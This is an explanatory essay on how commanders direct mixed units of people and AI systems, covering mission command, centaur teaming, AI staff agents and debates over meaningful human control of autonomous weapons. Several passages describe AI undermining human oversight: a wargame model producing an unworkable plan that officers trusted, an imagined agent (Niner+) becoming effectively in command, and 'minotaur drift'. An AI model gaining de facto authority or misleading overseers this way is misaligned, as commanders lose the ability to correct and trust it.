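# Centaur command and AI-enabled command: how commanders direct units of people and autonomous systems

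## How commanders direct units, and where machines enter

Centaur command and AI-enabled command are two ways of directing a military force that contains machines as well as people. In centaur command, a human leads and machines assist or execute. In AI-enabled command, artificial intelligence does part of the commander's staff work, such as building a picture of the battlefield, planning and drafting orders. Armies are interested in both because they are adding drones and ground robots to units built for people. In these mixed units, one commander directs both people and autonomous or remotely operated machines. Officers and researchers disagree about how that commander should treat the machines, and they argue largely in terms of older ideas about commanding people.

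### Command and control

Command and control are distinct, though soldiers tend to use the words together. Command is the authority and responsibility to decide, direct and lead, and whoever holds it must answer for the result. Control is monitoring and adjusting how subordinates carry out their orders.

*Command* (2024), the Australian Defence Force's doctrine for officers, divides command into five elements. A commander has responsibility for the mission and for the people and resources assigned to it, lawful authority to give orders, and accountability for the outcome. The commander also makes decisions and leads. Authority goes to a named individual, never to a group, and that individual answers for whatever the unit does or fails to do, even without knowing of it. The doctrine gives the example of General Joseph Votel, who headed US Central Command in 2017 when a raid in Yemen killed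 an American serviceman, destroyed an aircraft and caused between four and twelve civilian casualties. Votel told a Senate committee that he was responsible for the raid. The US Army's *Mission Command* (2019) states the underlying rule that commanders can delegate authority but not responsibility.

Control consists of direction, feedback, information and communication. The commander issues orders, units report back, the staff compare the reports with the plan, and the commander adjusts. Much of this is arithmetic about fuel, distances and rates of movement, and the Australian Defence Force calls control more a science than an art. It states as a principle, without argument, that command depends on "actions only human beings can perform, despite the advance of technology". Few people would deny that software can do much of the comparing and calculating in control. It is much less clear whether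 a machine can give an order, or receive one as a subordinate does.

### Mission command

Commanders can control their subordinates tightly or loosely. Under prescriptive command, they issue detailed plans and expect strict compliance, which suits operations where a miscalculation would be disastrous but works badly when the situation changes faster than the orders. Under mission command, they say what to achieve and why, and subordinates decide how. Nobody uses either in pure form. Before the attack on Hamel in 1918, the Australian general John Monash wanted tanks to lead, but his subordinates persuaded him to have the infantry lead behind an artillery barrage. He then insisted that everyone stick to the agreed plan, because he had seen tanks and infantry get in each other's way in Flanders the year before and his troops were still learning to fight beside tanks. They took the village and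 the ground around it in 93 minutes.

The US Army traces mission command to the reforms that followed Prussia's defeat by Napoleon at Jena in 1806. The historian David Stahel, in *Auftragstaktik (Mission Command)*, doubts that the link is so direct. He starts in December 1858, when Prince William, the regent of Prussia, ordered his generals to stop interfering too early in their subordinates' work. New breech-loading rifles soon strengthened the case, because they broke up massed columns and left more decisions to junior officers. Helmuth von Moltke, who ran the Prussian general staff from 1857, taught that no plan extends with any certainty beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force. Conservative officers objected that an attack would lose its mass and firepower if every subordinate chose his own method. They lost the argument with the field manual of 1888, and the word *Auftragstaktik*,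 roughly "mission tactics", appeared in print in the following decade.

German units practised the doctrine less consistently than its later reputation suggests. Stahel reports a study by the historian Marco Sigg of three German divisions in the Second World War, which found that independent action was rare at the lower levels. Radio was one reason, because it let superiors lead from close behind. A German training document of 1944 put deviation from orders at 5 per cent. Generals, however, used the doctrine as a licence to go beyond their orders. Sigg's divisions were mostly on the defensive, which may have left less room for initiative. But the finding about radio is relevant to any army that is now connecting its units more closely, because better communications make independence less necessary and tempt superiors to withdraw it.

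Western armies nevertheless adopted mission command after studying Germany's early victories in that war, according to *Moltke's Mission Command Philosophy*. The US Army wrote a version of the German principles into its operations manual in 1982. Interest revived after Iraq and Afghanistan, where centralised control could not keep up with the fighting, according to Jensen and Kwon's *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command* (2025). NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine* (2022) lists mission command as one of its four tenets and summarises it as "centralized intent and decentralized execution". Mission command is harder to practise than to adopt on paper. For *Multinational Mission Command* (2025), Sjøgren and Nilsson interviewed 33 senior NATO leaders and found that the alliance's commanders lacked some of the means national armies use to instil the habit. Human headquarters therefore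 do not reliably meet the standard against which people now measure machines.

### The working parts

The US Army bases mission command on seven principles: competence, mutual trust, shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders, disciplined initiative and risk acceptance. The Australians have the same seven and add verification, meaning that the commander keeps checking.

The commander's intent is a short statement of an operation's purpose, method and desired end state. The purpose is why the unit is there, in terms of the larger operation. The method outlines in a few lines how the whole force will reach the end state, which is the set of conditions that should hold when the operation is over. The Americans use "key tasks" in place of the Australians' "method". Commanders write the intent themselves, keep it to about a paragraph and deliver it in person if they can, so that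 subordinates can ask what it means. Soldiers two levels down should be able to remember it. It gives them a goal when the plan fails and sets the limits of what they may do on their own.

Mission orders follow from the commander's intent. They state what the subordinate must achieve and why, and let the subordinate decide how. This works only if both share an understanding of the problem, the ground and the risks. Part of that understanding comes from conversation, including the "backbrief", in which the subordinate explains the task back to the commander. The rest comes from years of common training. *Re-Envisioning Command and Control* (McDowell, Novoseller and colleagues, 2024) notes that Moltke cultivated officers so interchangeable that they could predict one another's actions without exchanging messages.

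Commanders and subordinates have to trust each other. Commanders delegate more to people whose competence they have seen, and subordinates take risks only if they expect their commander to support them after an honest mistake. Disciplined initiative, which is independent action within the commander's intent, is a duty. Under the US Army's rules, subordinates must depart from their orders when they cannot reach the commander or when a fleeting opportunity leaves no time to ask. They should weigh whether the action furthers the higher commander's intent, and whether the gain is worth the risk of disrupting the coordination of the wider operation. The commander accepts that some of these decisions will turn out badly. The Australian Defence Force wants officers to censure inaction more severely than an error of judgement made in good faith.

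An invented order shows how the parts fit together. A company commander tells a platoon leader:

> Block the bridge at the mill by 0600. The purpose is to keep enemy tanks away from our supply convoy while it fords the river downstream. The method is to move up the eastern track, mine the approach and cover it with missiles. The end state is that the convoy is across by 0900, no enemy vehicle is on our bank, and your platoon is fit to move on.

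At 0540 the platoon leader finds the bridge already lying in the river. Her scouts report tanks driving towards a railway bridge two kilometres upstream, and the enemy is jamming her radio. Taken literally, her task is complete, since nothing will cross at the mill, but the convoy is still in danger. She takes the missiles to the railway bridge, leaves four soldiers at the mill to watch the river, and sends a runner to the company.

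The move serves the purpose, which is the more important test. It also carries a risk. Friendly mortar crews expect nobody upstream and might fire on her, so the runner leaves before she does. The intent also rules out crossing the river to chase the tanks if they turn back, because the commander wants the platoon on this bank and fit to move. Most of what she relied on was not in the order. She knew how exposed a convoy is in the middle of a ford, and she knew her commander well enough to expect his backing.

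### Degrees of autonomy and the "loop"

Her platoon could have used a robot in several ways that morning. A soldier would have steered a remotely operated robot over a radio link, and the jamming would have stopped it. A supervised robot would have driven the route itself while a soldier watched and stepped in when necessary. A robot acting alone on a task would have received a destination, a job and some limits, then carried on without further input. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, describe autonomy as a spectrum with many points between these, and observe that armies still mostly use their robots by remote control. A single robot can also be more autonomous in some functions than in others. A ground robot may find its own way across a field but be unable to fire until a soldier presses a button, so calling a machine "autonomous" is of little use without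 saying which functions it performs on its own.

People usually describe the human's role in decisions to use force by its position relative to a loop, the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. With a human *in the loop*, the machine can find a target and propose an attack, but a person must approve it before the machine acts. A human *on the loop* watches the machine act and can stop it. When the human is *off the loop* (many writers say "out of the loop"), the machine completes the cycle with nobody placed to intervene, although somebody still chose to launch it, where, and with what limits.

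Governments define autonomous weapons by much the same test. The US Department of Defense defines them as systems that can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The *Rolling text* (2025) of the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons (GGE on LAWS) provisionally describes them as weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention.

Terms like "in the loop" and "off the loop" are handy, but they describe only a person's position, not how much influence that person has. A soldier in the loop may have three seconds to approve a target from a blurred image and a confidence percentage. A soldier who set tight limits on a well-tested machine an hour ago is now off the loop, but may have had more influence over what it hits.

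### Meaningful human control

The demand for meaningful human control tries to capture what the loop phrases miss. It is the demand that a human understand a weapon system's actions and be able to intervene in them. It arose from the fear that weapons might one day roam a wide area for long periods with no supervisor to turn to. No definition has won general agreement. Hepworth and colleagues, drawing on earlier reviews of the literature by Merel Ekelhof and Amanda Eklund, find four elements that commonly recur:

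- Operators have enough training and experience with the weapon to make informed decisions, and the system gives them clear and reliable information.
- A person can change the system's settings, switch it off or stop a particular attack, and has enough time to understand the situation before doing so.
- Designers and testers have made sure that the system behaves predictably and reliably.
- An accountability framework covers the weapon's whole life, from design to decommissioning.

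Three of the four can be settled largely before a battle. Intervention has to happen during the fighting, and it needs a working link and some seconds to spare, both of which an enemy will try to take away. Hepworth and colleagues object to meaningful human control partly for this reason. They find it paradoxical to buy autonomous machines and then supervise them so closely that the autonomy is wasted. They are arguing for a rival concept, but requiring that somebody be able to intervene does conflict with mission command, which exists for the moments when a superior cannot.

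Diplomats have been moving towards looser wording. By March 2026 the UN group's draft called for "context appropriate human judgment and control", ThePrint reported. According to a UN transcript, Turkey said such phrases should not be read as requiring constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. In September, 128 states reached consensus on a text, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

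### Four positions

There are four views on how command should work in units of people and machines. Supporters of centaur command and AI-enabled command leave the decisions to a human and have machines assist, advise or execute. Others would treat machines as subordinates that act within the commander's intent, which some of them call meaningful human command. A third proposal is the minotaur, the reverse of the centaur, in which a machine directs people. Others reject all three because they hold that command exists only between humans, so people can control machines but not command them.

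The disagreement is partly about facts: what machines in mixed units do today, whether people and machines can act on the same intent, how many machines one commander can direct, and what happens when the links fail. It is also about whether soldiers rely on machines too much or too little, and who is responsible when a machine does something wrong.

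## Centaur command and AI-enabled command, where the human decides

Paul Scharre, who served in the US Army's 75th Ranger Regiment before becoming a defence analyst, did most to popularise the idea of centaur command, named after the creature of Greek myth with a human head and torso on a horse's body. He made the case early in *The Human Element in Robotic Warfare* (2015) and developed it in his article *Centaur Warfighting* (2016). AI-enabled command applies the idea in the headquarters.

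### The case for the centaur

Scharre argues that machines outperform people at fast, precise or repetitive tasks in fairly structured settings but are "brittle", meaning that they fail, often badly, outside the conditions their designers planned for. People are slower but cope better with ambiguity and surprise. Scharre calls choosing between them a false choice, because an army that picks one gives up the strengths of the other. He wrote in 2016 that the best systems will be "hybrid cognitive architectures that leverage the advantages of each". In these systems, people still command the mission but no longer perform every task by hand.

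His example is the C-RAM, a gun that the US Army uses against incoming rockets, artillery shells and mortar bombs. It is a land version of the navy's Phalanx, a radar-controlled 20-millimetre gun. The system detects a shell, tracks it and aims, because nobody could aim fast enough by hand. It could also fire without anyone's help, but the army requires a person to authorise each engagement. The operator is there to notice when the gun is pointing at a friendly helicopter. An infrared camera lets the operators look at the object before they open fire, according to Wikipedia's *C-RAM*.

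*Centaur Warfighting* separates three roles a person may have in using a weapon. An essential operator does something without which the weapon cannot work. A moral agent judges whether using force is right. A fail-safe steps in when the machine malfunctions or circumstances change. The C-RAM's crew are no longer essential operators, since the gun can carry out the whole engagement, but they still judge whether using force is right and can stop a mistake.

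The operators have only seconds to decide. Automation of this kind is common in air defence, and *Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue (v.1)* (Watts and Bode, 2021) lists the automated features of 28 systems. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wants Congress to guarantee operators at least five seconds before an autonomous lethal engagement. It argues that with less time, a person merely approves what the machine proposes. But ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) would exempt time-critical defensive systems from the rule. Guns like the C-RAM, the standard example of a centaur, are the obvious candidates for that exemption because they are used in the kind of fighting that leaves people the least time for judgement.

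In 2015 Scharre expected machines to remain brittle "barring major advances" in methods such as neural networks. Those advances came, and in 2023 he said in the U.S. Army War College's podcast *AI: Centaurs Versus Minotaurs* that the progress of the previous two years had surprised him and that GPT-4 matched people on a range of cognitive tasks. He now argued that some tasks should go to whichever partner does them better, but that there may be others that only humans should do, however good machines become. This second argument doesn't depend on machines' limits, but it has a greater drawback, which Scharre acknowledged: a country that keeps a decision for humans on principle may have to accept worse decisions in a war it could lose.

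### What became of centaur chess

Scharre took the idea of the centaur from chess. Garry Kasparov, the world champion, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997 and then promoted a form of the game in which each player consults a chess program but decides each move. In November 2015, Robert Work, the US deputy secretary of defence, made human-machine teaming a centrepiece of Pentagon strategy, and Scharre (2015) used the chess precedent to explain the policy in *Human-Machine Combat Teaming*. Scharre's think tank also repeated a favourable anecdote from Work, in which two amateurs with three PCs won $20,000 against a field of grandmasters and supercomputers.

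In chess tournaments between 2005 and 2008, human-machine teams beat the best humans and the best engines (Shoresh, 2024, *Modeling the Centaur*). The players said they had learned where they were stronger than their program, even though it was superhuman overall. Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a machine and a good process would beat a strong player with a machine and a bad process. Officers still cite this rule. *Weak Human, Strong Force* (Phillips-Levine, Kanaan and colleagues, 2022) applied advanced chess to military AI, and *Designing AI Integration*, Noll and McConnell's advice to the US Army's staff college, opens with Kasparov's rule.

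Engines then improved until the human had little left to add. A useful measure here is synergy, which compares the team with its stronger member working alone:

> synergy = team's performance − performance of the better partner alone

A team of a human and a chess engine can easily beat the human alone and still have negative synergy, meaning that it does worse than the engine would alone. According to *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning* (2026), a review of chess research, as engines get stronger, the human has fewer chances to improve a choice but just as many to make it worse.

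Suppose an engine gets 95 of 100 yes-or-no decisions right, and a human overrules ten of them. Three of the overrulings correct mistakes and seven reverse correct decisions, so the team gets 91 right. The human helps only if more than half of the overrulings are correct, which becomes harder as the engine makes fewer mistakes.

In correspondence chess, players have days for each move and may use any engine, but they now have fewer chances to improve on the engines' play. Hans Berliner won the fifth world championship with twelve more wins than losses. Jon Edwards won the 32nd with only two more, and one of his wins came from a clerical error. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023) describes an older game in which he found a rook move that led to a won endgame too far ahead for the engines of the time to calculate. Engines built on neural networks have since closed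 most such gaps. *Not all draws are the same* (Nickel, 2025) reports that by late 2025 about 98 per cent of games in many tournaments were ending in draws. Hardware now matters a good deal too. *Human Champion of Computer Chess* (Edwards, 2023) attributes the Russian team's finish near the bottom of the correspondence Olympiad mainly to sanctions, which kept its players from buying powerful computers.

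Scharre accepts the result, and said in the U.S. Army War College podcast that the human no longer adds any value in chess and "just gets in the way". He cited Kasparov's later description of the human as a shepherd who picks the right program for the job and lets it play. Shoresh found some support for teams. He combined a program that imitates human players with a strong engine and found that, in principle, choosing well between their moves could beat both. But a network he trained to make that choice did so better than a chess expert. Combining two kinds of player may therefore still be better than using one, but a human may not be the best judge of which move to play.

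The chess analogy no longer supports the claim that a human improves the machine's decisions. The human could still add value in war, where the pieces are hidden, the rules change and the enemy tampers with the sensors. Some mistakes in war also matter more than others. In my invented chess example, the human's input loses the engine four points, but a C-RAM crew that wrongly holds fire several times and once saves a helicopter full of soldiers may have done well. This is a better argument for the human veto than anything in chess, but it depends on how often crews catch the grave mistakes. Experiments on automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, bear directly on that.

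### How AI agents would do the staff's work

A commander's staff collects information, works out options, writes orders and tracks their execution. Western armies divide the staff into numbered sections, an arrangement that goes back to Napoleon's army. In a joint headquarters, J2 handles intelligence, J3 current operations, J4 logistics and J5 plans, with the numbers running up to J9. In AI-enabled command, software agents take over much of what these sections do. These agents are programs, now usually built on large language models, that take in data and work towards a goal in several steps, using other software along the way.

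The work would run roughly like this:

1. Agents gather reports from units, drones and satellites and merge them into one picture. Matei and Reed (2025), in *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, call this condensation, and call the reverse flow, in which software boils guidance down for the units at the front, distillation.
2. Other agents analyse the mission, the ground and the enemy. At the US Army's staff college, Small Wars Journal's *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (2026) relates, two students with a set of specialised agents took on the mission analysis that a staff of 14 students did in the traditional way.
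3. An intelligence agent sets out what the enemy might do and where to look for signs of it. A fires agent uses this to propose where artillery or missiles should strike, and checks the idea against the ammunition in stock.
4. Planning agents combine such pieces into several courses of action, which are outline plans for the whole force. Agents playing the enemy attack each plan and look for its weak points.
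5. The commander compares the options, asks for changes and chooses one.
6. Agents draft the orders. As the operation unfolds they compare new reports with the plan and suggest adjustments.

The human's formal role is the fifth step, but the decision depends on the earlier steps because software has drawn up the options and assembled the picture the commander uses to choose among them. A human staff also shapes the commander's choices in this way, but staff officers can explain what they left out, and the commander has usually watched them work.

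### Replacing the Napoleonic staff

The most detailed proposal of this kind is Jensen and Strohmeyer's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* (2025), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington. They argue that headquarters have grown too big because each new kind of warfare added specialists, who need coordinating. A large headquarters is also easy to find. In his summary for Defense One, *AI is about to reshape command structures*, Jensen points to the "graveyard of command posts" in Ukraine, where static Russian headquarters became targets for artillery, missiles and drones. A smaller staff would be harder to hit, and Jensen and Strohmeyer expect agents to cut planning from days to minutes. They say agents should enhance human judgement, not replace it.

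Jensen and Strohmeyer sketch three alternatives, each based on a sociologist's theory of how people produce knowledge. In the *networked staff*, based on Bruno Latour's theory, the staff keeps its usual sections but makes them smaller, and each section works through its own agent. The intelligence agent passes its estimate directly to the fires agent, and human experts review what the agents offer the commander. This review is a safeguard, but it may slow everything down. The staff also fails if the links between agents break.

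The *relational staff*, after Harrison White, has hardly any sections. Clusters of agents act as rival planning teams, each able to run a whole planning cycle in seconds. A commander might tell one cluster to plan an area defence that funnels the enemy into artillery fire and another to plan a strike that disrupts the attack before it starts, then choose between the two plans. The commander's ability limits how useful this staff can be, because an officer without enough experience will not know what to ask.

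The *adaptive staff* model draws on Andrew Abbott's work and has people and agents work together throughout the planning process. A small human staff might ask a planning agent for a defence along a ridge and a river, and add lessons from past battles. Operations agents then revise the plan to fit the state of the units, their supplies and the enemy's likely approach. Officers direct further revisions as reports come in.

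Jensen and Strohmeyer compared three staff designs across three Chinese campaigns (a blockade, a missile bombardment and a landing) and report that the adaptive staff scored highest in all of them. They loaded more than 200 texts on theory, doctrine and Chinese strategy into a language-model platform, and had ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude develop the designs, list their strengths and weaknesses, and assess how they would perform. Three workshops of about ten experienced officers each then discussed the results, but no staff of any of the three kinds fought the campaigns. Jensen and Strohmeyer call the findings "only illustrative", which is fair, because the models judged descriptions of organisations, and a description full of feedback loops and adaptation may simply read well. In a shorter article, Jensen writes that the adaptive model "outperformed alternatives in each case", which sounds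 like a stronger test than the one they ran.

The Pentagon's AI office paid for the research, and Strohmeyer works for Scale AI, which makes the platform the team used. These ties don't make the designs bad. The paper mainly calls for a long campaign of experiments with real staffs, and its own evidence shows why one is necessary. It also acknowledges a drawback that may be hard to measure in experiments. Officers come to understand a problem by working through it, so they may lose that understanding if agents deliver the plan.

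### Software that learns its commander

Clint Hinote, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, would go further than giving the commander better assistants. Hinote (2024), in *Reimagining Command and Control with Human-Machine Teams*, proposes "command algorithms" that a commander and staff train through thousands of simulated battles before a war. When it starts, they send copies to subordinate headquarters. If the enemy cuts the links, each headquarters still has software that reflects how the commander wants to fight, in far more detail than a written order could. Hinote offers a division of decisions as a set of hypotheses, and expects some of them to be wrong:

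| Who decides | Decisions |
|---|---|
| Humans | Going to war; using lethal force at all, and within what limits; stopping early; recognising that an algorithm is misbehaving |
| Machines, with a human veto | Identifying targets; matching weapons to targets |
| Humans and machines together | Choosing a strategy or tactic; adopting changes to it |
| Machines | Recognising that conditions have changed; suggesting how to adapt |

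The second row differs from the C-RAM, whose crew are in the loop. Hinote would put people on the loop when machines choose targets, so an attack goes ahead if the officer is distracted or overloaded. Humans still decide by setting the limits beforehand, but they decide less than Scharre's example suggests.

Hinote thinks "in the loop" and "on the loop" don't describe what people would mainly do, so he prefers "inside the loop". Officers would watch for signs that the algorithm was departing from the commander's intent and correct it during the fighting. For instance, it might mistake decoys for real targets, or use up scarce missiles too quickly because it has miscalculated their chances of success. He thinks going back to human-only command would be too slow. He admits that checking is easy only in some areas. An experienced planner can see at once whether software has matched aircraft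 to refuelling tankers sensibly, but nobody can see the electromagnetic spectrum, where radios and radars compete with jammers. Some algorithms will also face real conditions for the first time in battle, since no test range can reproduce a wave of hypersonic missiles.

The subordinate must already understand the commander's intent well to spot the algorithm's mistakes, so the software cannot replace the shared understanding on which mission command depends. It may also weaken the subordinate's independence. Radio once made it tempting for German generals to lead their juniors too closely, and an algorithm trained by the superior would be present in the junior's headquarters even when the radio was off.

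An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional website, imagines something similar at a much lower level, the battlegroup, which has about 600 to 1,200 soldiers and a commander with a staff of ten to fifteen. "Niner+", named after the commander's radio callsign, is an AI agent that has trained with one officer for years. It has learned when that officer becomes impetuous or tends to send tanks farther than their fuel allows. It checks the draft of the commander's intent against orders from above, simulates courses of action tens of thousands of times, and plays the enemy to look for weaknesses in the plan. The officer always makes the final decision.

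The article also describes what could go wrong. Armoured vehicles have little spare power for computing, and a data link to a distant server would give away the commander's position. Commanders might stay at headquarters to be near the machine when they ought to be forward with their troops. They would also get less practice in making their own judgements, which they would have to rely on if the system failed. A young intelligence officer whom the commander has known for a few weeks would struggle to contradict an agent that the commander has trusted for years. If the commander is killed, the successor could switch Niner+ off, but the battlegroup would then lose everything it has learned. If the successor instead keeps the agent and defers to it because it knows the battlegroup better, the agent is effectively in command. The author doubts that keeping a human formally in charge would prevent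 this.

### Where people should stay in charge

William Barry, Chase Metcalf and Aaron Wilcox of the US Army War College accept that machines will take over some decisions. Writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, they propose the "strategic centaur", a senior leader who uses AI to think faster but keeps decisions about starting, widening and ending a war. They note that centaur chess stops working when players have less than a minute per move. Tactical fighting is often that fast, and they expect machines to lead there and think this is sometimes appropriate. They reject the idea of a "generative AI general officer", because decisions about a war's purpose involve moral judgements that data cannot settle. Strategy also usually allows more time, although they worry that AI will shorten it by rewarding whoever strikes first.

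Barry and Wilcox extended the idea in a later Modern War Institute article on the "neocentaur", which has a version for each level of war. They see the greatest danger at the middle level, in division and corps headquarters, where understaffed teams must respond to the current battle while planning the next. A division operations officer told them that in a crisis it is easier "to edit than create". Tired officers who edit a machine's plan will tend to accept it, and Barry and Wilcox call the resulting gradual handover of authority to the machine "minotaur drift".

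They would address this by matching the tool to the task. Some planning tasks have a right answer, such as calculating how much time and fuel a brigade needs to drive from an airfield to its positions, which takes a good planner several hours. For these, they want software that gives the same answer every time. They would keep purely generative tools away from planning and supply teams because they expect such tools to suppress unusual ideas. For small units in combat, they would use AI to help leaders understand what is happening, since ground robots still move badly over rough terrain.

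This is more practical than a general instruction to keep a human in the loop. But the argument for keeping generative AI out of planning relies on the claim that such models cannot reason about unprecedented situations because they learn from existing text. Hinote disagrees. He points to AlphaGo, the program that found new ways to play the board game Go, and says it would be surprising if algorithms trained to direct operations did not find new strategies. AlphaGo does show that a program can learn from data and still produce something new, but it learned largely by playing a game with fixed rules, so it does not prove that a machine will be original in war.

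### Maven, COA-GPT and the wargames

The Maven Smart System already does some of this work. The software brings sensor data onto one map, marks possible targets and helps a staff match them to weapons. The Lieber Institute's *Fighting at Machine Speed* lists it among three AI systems that could shorten the US Army's response to enemy artillery. The best-known claim for Maven comes from the army's 18th Airborne Corps, where Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported in 2024 that about 20 people using it could match the output of a targeting operation that had employed more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

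That is a 99 per cent reduction, but it compares a corps in exercises with a headquarters at war two decades earlier, and much besides Maven had changed in between. It also measures only how efficiently a staff processes targets, which can improve without the staff choosing them any better. US forces later used Maven in the 2026 war against Iran, and the Washington Post, cited by ARI, reported on the role of Anthropic's AI in that campaign. Wartime use shows that commanders find such tools worth having, but not how they would have decided without them.

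Vinicius Goecks and Nicholas Waytowich of the US Army Research Laboratory built COA-GPT (2024), a language-model system that turns a description of the mission, terrain and forces into courses of action within seconds. A commander can comment on a plan and have the system revise it. Goecks and Waytowich tested it in a military version of the computer game StarCraft II, where it achieved the mission better than earlier AI methods but lost more of its own troops. A commander might reject such a plan at once, or might overlook the likely losses if the plan looks finished. Goecks and Waytowich rely on the commander's comments to address this, but the commander has to know to ask for a plan with fewer casualties. The game is also a poor model of war because its units always follow orders.

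In a US Air Force exercise in Las Vegas, programmers spent two weeks building AI tools, which staff officers then used to make decisions in high-pressure scenarios. The tools made decision-making seven times faster, according to air force figures in Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making 'seven-fold' in Air Force experiment*. Speed matters a great deal when the target is a missile launcher about to move, but less in planning, where a staff can reach a bad plan quickly and then grow attached to it.

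*AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a wargame set in the Pacific, held at the Army War College on 18 July 2025. One team had Donovan, a Scale AI system then running GPT-4o. The organisers had discouraged the players from using it at the start. As soon as they could, the players asked it for a solution, and it produced a plausible plan that ignored limits on resources. Half an hour into the game, they realised that the plan would not work. One of them still defended it, saying, "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

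A less obvious failure occurred in an exercise on 1 July, when students were writing US policy for the aftermath of a Chinese cyber-attack. Neither the students, the scenario nor the AI mentioned Taiwan. The facilitator noticed the omission and attributed it to Taiwan having dropped out of the news. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that generative AI cannot raise a consideration that nobody has supplied. They call their own evidence anecdotal, and one exercise with a model that newer ones have since surpassed cannot establish that conclusion. The students missed Taiwan too. The exercise does show that a staff should not rely on AI to identify what the staff has overlooked.

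In Defense One, Jensen responds to cases like these by calling for education. He writes that untrained users treat a model as a substitute for thinking, and that even a smart model can't make up for a lazy user. He wants officers to learn how agents work and to build some themselves. Wilcox and Metcalf also want training, in which officers push models until they fail, but they add that people should think a problem through before they consult the machine. That rule would have helped the Pacific team, though it takes up some of the time the agents were supposed to save.

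Much of the debate still relies on imagined scenarios. Jensen, Tadross and Strohmeyer (2025) open *Agentic Warfare Is Here. Will America Be the First Mover?* in a fictional operations centre. Wilcox and Metcalf open in another, where an exhausted lieutenant colonel has 60 seconds to approve a strike over the Baltic. After trying AI-assisted planning at the US Marine Corps staff college, Chapa and Cantu (2025) write in *Human-Machine Planning* that enthusiasm for generative AI has outpaced results in both companies and the armed forces.

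### Chinese views

American writers often justify AI staffs by pointing to China. Chinese doctrine aims to paralyse an opponent's decision-making through cyber-attacks, jamming and long-range strikes, which Jensen and Strohmeyer take as a reason to make headquarters smaller and faster. The same threat is also a reason for caution, because a staff that depends on AI has more networks to attack. Chinese military writers disagree about how much of command to give to machines. Elsa Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017) describes a strong interest in combining human and machine intelligence, using software to help commanders follow the battle and weigh their options. Some of the officers she quotes foresaw a point at which people could no longer keep up with the fighting and would have to leave most decisions to machines. Others doubt the technology is ready. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University,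 who reviewed 59 Chinese journal articles for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), found experts worried about poor data, vulnerable networks and systems that commanders could not trust.

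## Machines as subordinates within the commander's intent

Some researchers would give a machine a mission much as a captain gives one to a lieutenant. The commander explains the mission's purpose, sets limits, specifies which events to report, and then turns to other work. People still have authority over the machine, but they exercise most of it before the action starts, whereas the human in a centaur team has to be present when the decision comes up.

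Hepworth and colleagues have developed this view in most detail. They call it meaningful human command and sum it up as "human command, AI-supported control". The commander decides what the mission should achieve and why, and the machine works out how to achieve it.

### The case against constant supervision

They also object to meaningful human control because, besides wasting the autonomy a military has bought, it exposes machines to electronic attack. Close supervision needs a reliable, high-bandwidth radio link, which an enemy will try to jam. The more a machine depends on an operator to watch and step in, the more vulnerable it is. A machine that already has its orders can carry on without the link.

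Supervision also takes time. Armies want AI partly so that they can sense, decide and act faster than the enemy, and they lose that advantage if the machine stops for a person at each step. Armies don't supervise their own people this way either. A battalion commander answers for companies she cannot see, and relies on orders, training and rules to control how they act. Hepworth and colleagues want commanders to direct machines in the same way.

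Jamming will sometimes prevent a commander from supervising a machine, but it doesn't follow that the machine should carry on when that happens. Its designers could instead make it stop or turn back.

Nathan Wood (2026), of Hamburg University of Technology, argues that control does not require supervision. In *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, he says that his office temperature is under his control even though he sets the thermostat to 72°F and leaves it alone. He then imagines an anti-tank weapon that can tell tanks from cars but not from tractors or bulldozers. A commander who knows this can keep it away from farmland, or use it only at night, when farmers are unlikely to be in their fields. The commander can also set it to switch off after an hour. Nobody can recall the weapon once it is on its way, but Wood counts it as under meaningful human control because people set the rules it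 follows.

This supports the aim of Hepworth and colleagues but blurs their distinction between command and control. If limits set before launch are a form of control, then meaningful human command is a version of meaningful human control, not a replacement for it. Their objections apply mainly to the strict version of meaningful human control, which requires human control over each attack and is favoured by groups such as Human Rights Watch.

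Wood also disagrees with Hepworth and colleagues about what the machine is. He says that it executes processes and makes no decisions, and he wants people to confine it to a narrow area and a short time. Hepworth and colleagues call machines "active agents" in a team. They would give robots something like a rank, to show what each is fit for and how much initiative it may take. If surprises are possible, Wood would narrow the mission until they are unlikely, while Hepworth and colleagues would let the machine respond to them.

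### Intent, limits and reporting triggers

Long before the mission, engineers and officers test the machine and certify it for a certain kind of task, and commanders train with it to learn where it fails. For the mission itself, the commander gives the machine an intent, limits on how much risk, delay or exposure it may accept, and conditions under which it must report back. The machine acts and reports within those limits and is supposed to refer anything outside them to the commander.

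Hepworth and colleagues want designers to give the machine constraints and preferences that reflect the same law, ethics and doctrine as the commander's own choices. They don't expect anyone to predict each of the machine's actions, which they think may be impossible with AI in combat. A machine could split its mission into parts and pass them to other machines. That would add a second layer of delegation between the commander and the result, but the researchers' example involves only one vehicle.

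### A casualty evacuation

The example is a story about a fictional uncrewed ground vehicle. An infantry unit comes under fire, and a loitering munition (a drone that circles until it finds a target and then dives into it) hits an armoured vehicle. A soldier nearby is wounded and unconscious. The others control the bleeding behind the burning wreck, but the soldier needs surgery at once. Headquarters refuses to send an aircraft because of enemy anti-aircraft weapons. An ordinary ground evacuation would take more soldiers out of the fight and endanger them, so the commander decides to send the casualty in the uncrewed vehicle. A medic loads the soldier, whose vital signs appear on the medic's tablet and the vehicle's console.

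The commander briefs the vehicle aloud, in ordinary language, and tells it to deliver the soldier to surgical care. Its software proposes three routes:

- The fastest crosses open ground. The enemy is most likely to see the vehicle there, and may direct more fire at the rest of the unit.
- The second runs partly under trees, which hide the vehicle from drones, but debris often blocks the track.
- The third is well hidden but steep, narrow and slow, and could drain the vehicle's power.

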